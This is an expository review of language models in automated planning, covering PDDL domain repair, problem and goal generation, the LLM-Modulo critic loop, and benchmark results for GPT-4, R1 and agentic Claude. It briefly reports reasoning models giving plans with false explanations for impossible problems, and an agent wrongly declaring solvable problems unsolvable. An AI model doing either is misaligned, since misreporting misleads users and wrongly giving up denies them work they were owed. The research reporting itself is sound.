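Language models have also become much better at repairing domain files. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) asked language models to propose repairs, without tools, for 12 competition domains with randomly added or deleted preconditions and effects. The score combined the share of proposed repairs that were correct with the share of needed repairs that were proposed. At default settings, the best model released in 2025 scored 0.53 and the best released in 2026, GLM 5.2, scored 0.85. With more reasoning, GLM 5.2 reached 0.87.

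A conventional repair program scored only 0.49, but its repairs passed every test by design. Each test was a plan that should work or a plan that should fail. GLM 5.2's best-scoring repairs passed 82% of the tests on average, but only 6% in one domain. Even when the language models could see the tests, the best average was 92%.

The conventional program looks for the smallest set of changes that passes the tests and ignores what the names mean, so it can pass every test with the wrong repair. A language model can guess the author's intent from the names, but it may miss a change that the tests require. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest having a language model rank possible repairs and a conventional program ensure that the tests pass. They also warn that the language models may have memorized some of the answers, because the domains are public.

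### Problem files and goals

Even with a perfect domain model, a planner needs the right initial state and goal. The strongest recent language models write both well for simple domains. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave language models a correct domain file and a description of a problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced problem files with the right meaning 93% to 100% of the time in classical domains where the researchers could check this automatically. GPT-4.1-mini did so only 27% to 84% of the time, although nearly all of its files parsed.

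In domains with time or numerical quantities, the two stronger models wrote files that matched the structure of the reference file in only 7% to 25% of cases. This is a strict test, and some files that didn't match may still have been correct.

Problem size is less of an obstacle to writing planning models than to planning directly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) that Gemini 3 Flash always wrote correct problem files for Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks. When it had to plan directly, it solved at most 20% of problems with 30 blocks.

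Those descriptions spelled out the position of every block. In practice, someone might describe 10,000 blocks in a single sentence that would take tens of thousands of lines of PDDL to express. Jiang and colleagues avoided having the language model write all those lines by having it write a short Python program that generates the file.

Goals cause a different problem, because people ask for things that the domain model can't express. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of a company that tests video games. Half of the goals could not be translated into the given domain, and the right response to those was to say so. Six models from 2025 got 92% to 96% right and made one syntax error in total.

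The six models' most common mistake was to write a goal for a request that the domain could not express. They did this 18 times in total and wrongly refused nine times. A planner given such a goal may return a valid plan for something the user didn't ask for.

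## How external critics work in the LLM-Modulo framework

A language model that plans unreliably can still be useful if its plans are easy to check. Kambhampati and colleagues described LLM-Modulo, a loop based on this idea, in their 2024 position paper. A language model proposes a plan, and external critics either accept it or raise objections, which go into the next prompt. The name loosely refers to "satisfiability modulo theories", a method in which a general logic solver works with specialised ones, such as one for arithmetic.

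### One trip around the loop

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) includes part of a run that shows the steps. The specification was a request for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, on a budget of $1,400. The first prompt combined this request with a worked example and lists of available flights, rooms, restaurants and attractions. GPT-4o-mini replied with a candidate plan.

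Critics may need the plan in different forms, such as a timeline or a record of which action makes each later action possible. LLM-Modulo allows a language model to do this reformatting, with a syntax check on the result. In the Myrtle Beach run, GPT-4o-mini wrote its plan directly in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Before the other critics ran, a format critic checked that nothing was missing.

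The critics check a reformatted version of the language model's plan, and their approval applies only to that version. If the user follows the model's original wording instead, a mistake in the reformatting could make the approval worthless.

Hard critics check correctness, including timing, resources and whether each action's preconditions hold. VAL can be the hard critic when there is a PDDL model. Otherwise, a simulator or a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as intended) can be used. Soft critics check style and preferences, such as whether a robot's behaviour would seem odd to the people around it. The group lets language models act as soft critics because the correctness guarantee doesn't depend on soft critics. Language models are fairly unreliable in this role. Kambhampati's 2024 tutorial, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, reports that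 GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, caught 69% of the undesirable behaviours in a set of robot videos, and that 62% of its criticisms were valid.

The critics objected to the Myrtle Beach plan because the stay was too short for the room's minimum-nights rule and the breakfast on day three was invalid or missing from the data. A controller then combined the original request, the failed plan and both objections into the next prompt. More elaborate controllers can summarise the objections or vary the prompt to get a different kind of plan. The loop stops when the critics accept a plan or, in this study, after ten rounds. In the position paper's version, every hard critic must approve a plan, but a soft critic can't block it.

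### Where people come in

People have two jobs in LLM-Modulo. An expert works with a language model once per domain to write and correct the domain model that some of the critics use. The end user adds anything missing from the request, once per problem.

The position paper keeps people out of the inner loop, where plans go back and forth. Checking every attempt at a complicated plan would take too much of their time. They might also give away the answer without meaning to, which the group calls the Clever Hans effect, after a horse whose apparent arithmetic depended on its questioners' body language. If a person keeps rejecting plans and giving hints until the language model gets one right, the person may have done most of the planning. VAL avoids this problem because it generates its feedback mechanically from the domain model.

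### What the guarantee covers

If the hard critics are sound, every plan that LLM-Modulo returns is valid under the models and rules those critics use. The framework may run out of rounds without returning a plan, but this does not prove that the problem is impossible.

A plan can be valid according to the travel database and still be wrong about the real world. The worked example in the Myrtle Beach prompt, which is supposed to show a good plan, sends seven people to Charlotte, North Carolina, and books them an "Affordable Spacious Refurbished Room in Bushwick!" Bushwick is in Brooklyn, but the database lists the room under Charlotte, so a critic that compares plans with the database would accept it. The attraction records also have no field for opening hours, so a plan could pass even if it includes a museum visit on a day the museum is closed.

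A critic can also check less than the task requires. In one of the study's scheduling tasks, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible. Gundawar and colleagues describe only one critic besides the format check, and it tests whether each meeting is feasible. A schedule with one meeting would pass even if five were possible.

### GPT-4 with VAL as the critic

The position paper's first case study comes from the 2023 experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which VAL reported errors to GPT-4 for up to 15 rounds.

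| Domain | Solved within 15 rounds | Average rounds of feedback when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

The position paper presents these as GPT-4's improved scores, which understates the improvement, because GPT-4 had already failed all 150 problems. It solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems at the first attempt. If the 50 Blocksworld failures were typical, its overall score with feedback would be about 34% + (82% × 66%) = 88%.

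Even 88% is low for so many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.34)¹⁵ ≈ 99.8%.

If GPT-4's attempts at a problem were independent, an earlier failure would not change its chance of success on the next attempt, and it should have solved practically all 50 Blocksworld problems. The attempts were clearly not independent. Some problems are much harder for GPT-4 than others, and a problem it has failed once is more likely to be hard.

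GPT-4 repeats mistakes even without feedback, although feedback might also have steered it towards them. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same Blocksworld prompt repeatedly until VAL accepted a plan. Its score rose from 40% with one attempt to 68% with 15 and 72% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved over 99.9% of the problems within 15 attempts.

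The same experiment gives clearer evidence that detailed feedback helps with Blocksworld plans, which the group's earlier test on 50 problems had left open. GPT-4 solved 60 of 100 problems when VAL's feedback was only that the plan was wrong, 87 when it identified the first error, and 83 when it listed every error. Stechly and colleagues emphasise how little the type of feedback mattered across their tasks, but a gap of 27 problems in 100 is hard to attribute to chance. In Blocksworld, telling GPT-4 only that its plan was wrong worked no better than asking it again from scratch.

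Scores on Mystery Blocksworld stayed between 6% and 10% however detailed VAL's feedback was. A critic can't help much if the language model almost never proposes anything close to a valid plan.

### Travel and scheduling

The second case study used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests with budgets, room rules and other constraints. The position paper's baseline is 0.7%, the best result that earlier prompting methods achieved with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure as 0.6%, which would be one request out of 180.

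With critics and up to ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from no successful plans to nine (5%), and GPT-4 Turbo went from eight (4.4%) to 37 (20.6%). People score 100% on this benchmark.

Using all the critics together worked best. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the format critic alone led to two successful plans, the hard constraints alone to three and the common-sense constraints alone to five. These numbers are too small to show which kind of critic matters most.

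Gundawar and colleagues repeated the travel test with newer models and added three scheduling tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a meeting time | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

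GPT-4o's improvement on trips through several cities is the most impressive result here and probably the least typical. Without critics, it scored below the smaller GPT-4o-mini's 6.2%, so it may have been making a systematic mistake that feedback easily fixed. On the hardest trips, those with ten cities, GPT-4o solved none of 200 without critics and six with them.

The critics in these tests were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so a plan that passed every critic had already largely passed the benchmark. The models with critics also had ten attempts, while the models alone had one. The tests are a fair measure of whether the loop can find acceptable plans when good critics are available, but they provide no evidence about how well it works with critics that someone has to write from scratch.

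Changing how the loop generated candidates sometimes helped more than the critics' comments did. When the researchers removed from later prompts any rooms that a critic had already rejected, GPT-4o's TravelPlanner score rose from 21.1% to 36.1%. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several meeting times in each round and following up on all of them raised its score from 61.6% to 87.4%.

### Why use a language model when a planner exists?

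An obvious objection to LLM-Modulo is that classical planners are already sound and need much less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. In Guan and colleagues' household and logistics tests, the classical planner Fast Downward easily beat GPT-4, which received feedback from VAL and used the same domain models.

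Kambhampati's group argues that planners only accept problems written in their own formal language, while a language model will attempt any problem. Critics are also easier to combine than planners, because one can check the budget and another the timetable without either needing to know how to search for a plan. The group compares this to NASA mission planning, in which several people and programs each check a plan from their own perspective and certify that they have no objection. Similarly, automated programming relies on generating code and running unit tests, because no general solver can write software to order.

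This argument is good for problems that no solver can handle, but the group's case studies are not such problems. Blocksworld and Logistics are standard planning domains, and Gundawar and colleagues say that scheduling tasks like theirs can be modelled as constraint satisfaction problems, for which conventional solvers exist. Users can also pose any problem to the framework, but it can't guarantee that a plan meets a requirement if nobody has written a critic for it.

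A language model can also assist a planner. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans, most of them invalid, to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. In Logistics, it needed 51.3 steps from GPT-4's plan and 77.5 from an empty one. All the repaired plans were valid, but they were longer than the plans LPG found by itself, averaging 10.8 actions instead of 8.5 in Blocksworld and 32.2 instead of 23.7 in Logistics. For problems this small, the reduction in search is probably worth less than the cost of asking GPT-4.

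### Models trained on verifiers' signals

Another objection is that reasoning models such as o1 may not need a verifier after training if they have already learned from one during training.

The group explains reasoning models in Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* The best-documented example is DeepSeek's R1. During part of its training, R1 wrote several attempts at each question, and a program (the verifier) checked the final answers. R1 was then trained to write text more like the successful attempts. The group describes this as partially compiling the verifier's signal into the generator, a kind of "train time LLM-Modulo". It only works if the original model sometimes gets the answer right, since otherwise there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

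R1 solved 97% of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems and 42.6% of the obfuscated ones, at about $2 per hundred problems. In their summary of a 2026 podcast interview with Kambhampati, Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, the hosts say that o1 and R1 "moved the verifier from inference into post-training".

The group replies that reasoning models are better generators, but that only a check on the finished plan can guarantee it is correct. R1 got 18 of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems wrong, and its output doesn't reliably indicate which ones. VAL would identify all 18. Reasoning models also sometimes respond to impossible problems with a plan and an elaborate false explanation of why it works, which could easily mislead a user. The group found that o1's accuracy rose further when it was used as the generator in LLM-Modulo.

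This reply still holds for the best recent models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the hard tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues. But it supports a narrower role for critics than the 2024 position paper did. GPT-4 relied heavily on the loop of objections and retries to reach a valid plan. With a model that is right 97% of the time, the critic's main job is to catch the remaining failures, and how much that matters depends on how much harm a bad plan would do. Where a PDDL model already exists, running VAL takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it.

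### Agents that judge their own progress

More recent systems often let a language model act step by step and observe the results. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 102 Blocksworld problems from a planning competition.

In the direct version, Claude wrote a whole plan and a validator checked it. If the plan failed, Claude started again with no information about the failure. In the agent version, Claude took one action at a time in a simulator, saw the new state after each action, and could go back to the start at any time. Each method had three minutes per problem.

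The direct version solved 65 problems and the agent solved 68, while Fast Downward solved 87. With only one run per problem, the difference of three between the direct version and the agent could easily be due to chance. The agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem as the direct version.

Göbel and colleagues explain the small gain by comparing the agent with coding agents, which receive error messages and failed tests that point to what is wrong. The simulator showed Claude that an action was possible and what it changed, but not whether it had brought the goal closer. Claude had to judge that itself and sometimes judged badly. It gave up on six problems as unsolvable, but the direct version found valid plans for four of them.

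The explanation is plausible, and it fits the Blocksworld results in which GPT-4 did better when VAL identified an error. But no agent in the study received external progress signals, so the study did not test the explanation directly. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal to the simulator's feedback, which would be a better test.

As a plan validator, the simulator could confirm that a plan reached the goal, but it could not check Claude's claim in the six early exits that no such plan existed. An LLM-Modulo system that accepted such claims would need a separate critic to check them, such as a complete planner.

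### Who checks the critic?

The hardest objection is that if a language model helped write the domain model that VAL uses, VAL will apply any mistakes in it when checking plans.

A language model can write critics fairly well. In the first travel study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote code for eight critics, including checks on the budget and room type. Gundawar and colleagues found that the code typically needed only small fixes, such as correcting function calls, to match the existing critics. But someone writing critics for a new domain would have no existing ones to compare them with.

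Critics written by people can be wrong too. The benchmark's code for marking meeting-time problems accepted only one answer to each, although some had several correct answers. Gundawar and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the code to accept them all. The original code would have rejected valid answers, and a language model would have wasted rounds trying to fix correct plans.

Removing people from the process makes errors harder to find. *An LLM-modulo framework for automated PDDL domain model generation* (2025), a thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes a system in which language models write and correct domain files without human involvement. Fast Downward then finds plans and VAL validates them. Unless VAL uses a separate, trusted domain file, it can confirm only that a plan follows the rules in the generated one, even if those rules wrongly let a robot walk through walls.

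Some source of truth must come from outside the domain model. Guan and colleagues mainly rely on people for this, though they warn that people may certify an incorrect model. They don't expect users to catch every factual error by reading the model, because users think of some constraints only when they see a finished plan that violates them.

Valmeekam and colleagues showed 48 people GPT-4's suggested plans for Blocksworld problems. Three people mistakenly accepted incorrect suggestions, and two of them submitted these as their own answers. That is a low error rate, but Blocksworld is one of the simplest planning domains. Spotting a missing condition in a domain model with 22 household actions is surely much harder.

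A simulator can test thousands of plans and reveal both those the domain model wrongly allows and those it wrongly rules out. But as Kambhampati points out, simulators "don't fall from the sky". Someone has to write them, and if the same language model writes both the simulator and the domain model, both may contain the same mistake. A simulator that people built earlier for another purpose is better evidence, as long as it includes the physical details that matter for the plan.

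Known valid plans are the easiest way to test a planning model. Running them through VAL exposes conditions that are too strict, like the one in GPT-4's microwave action, but rarely exposes missing ones. To find missing conditions, someone has to think of plans that ought to fail. A person who forgot that a robot shouldn't pull one lunch box out from under another probably wouldn't think to include a plan that does it.
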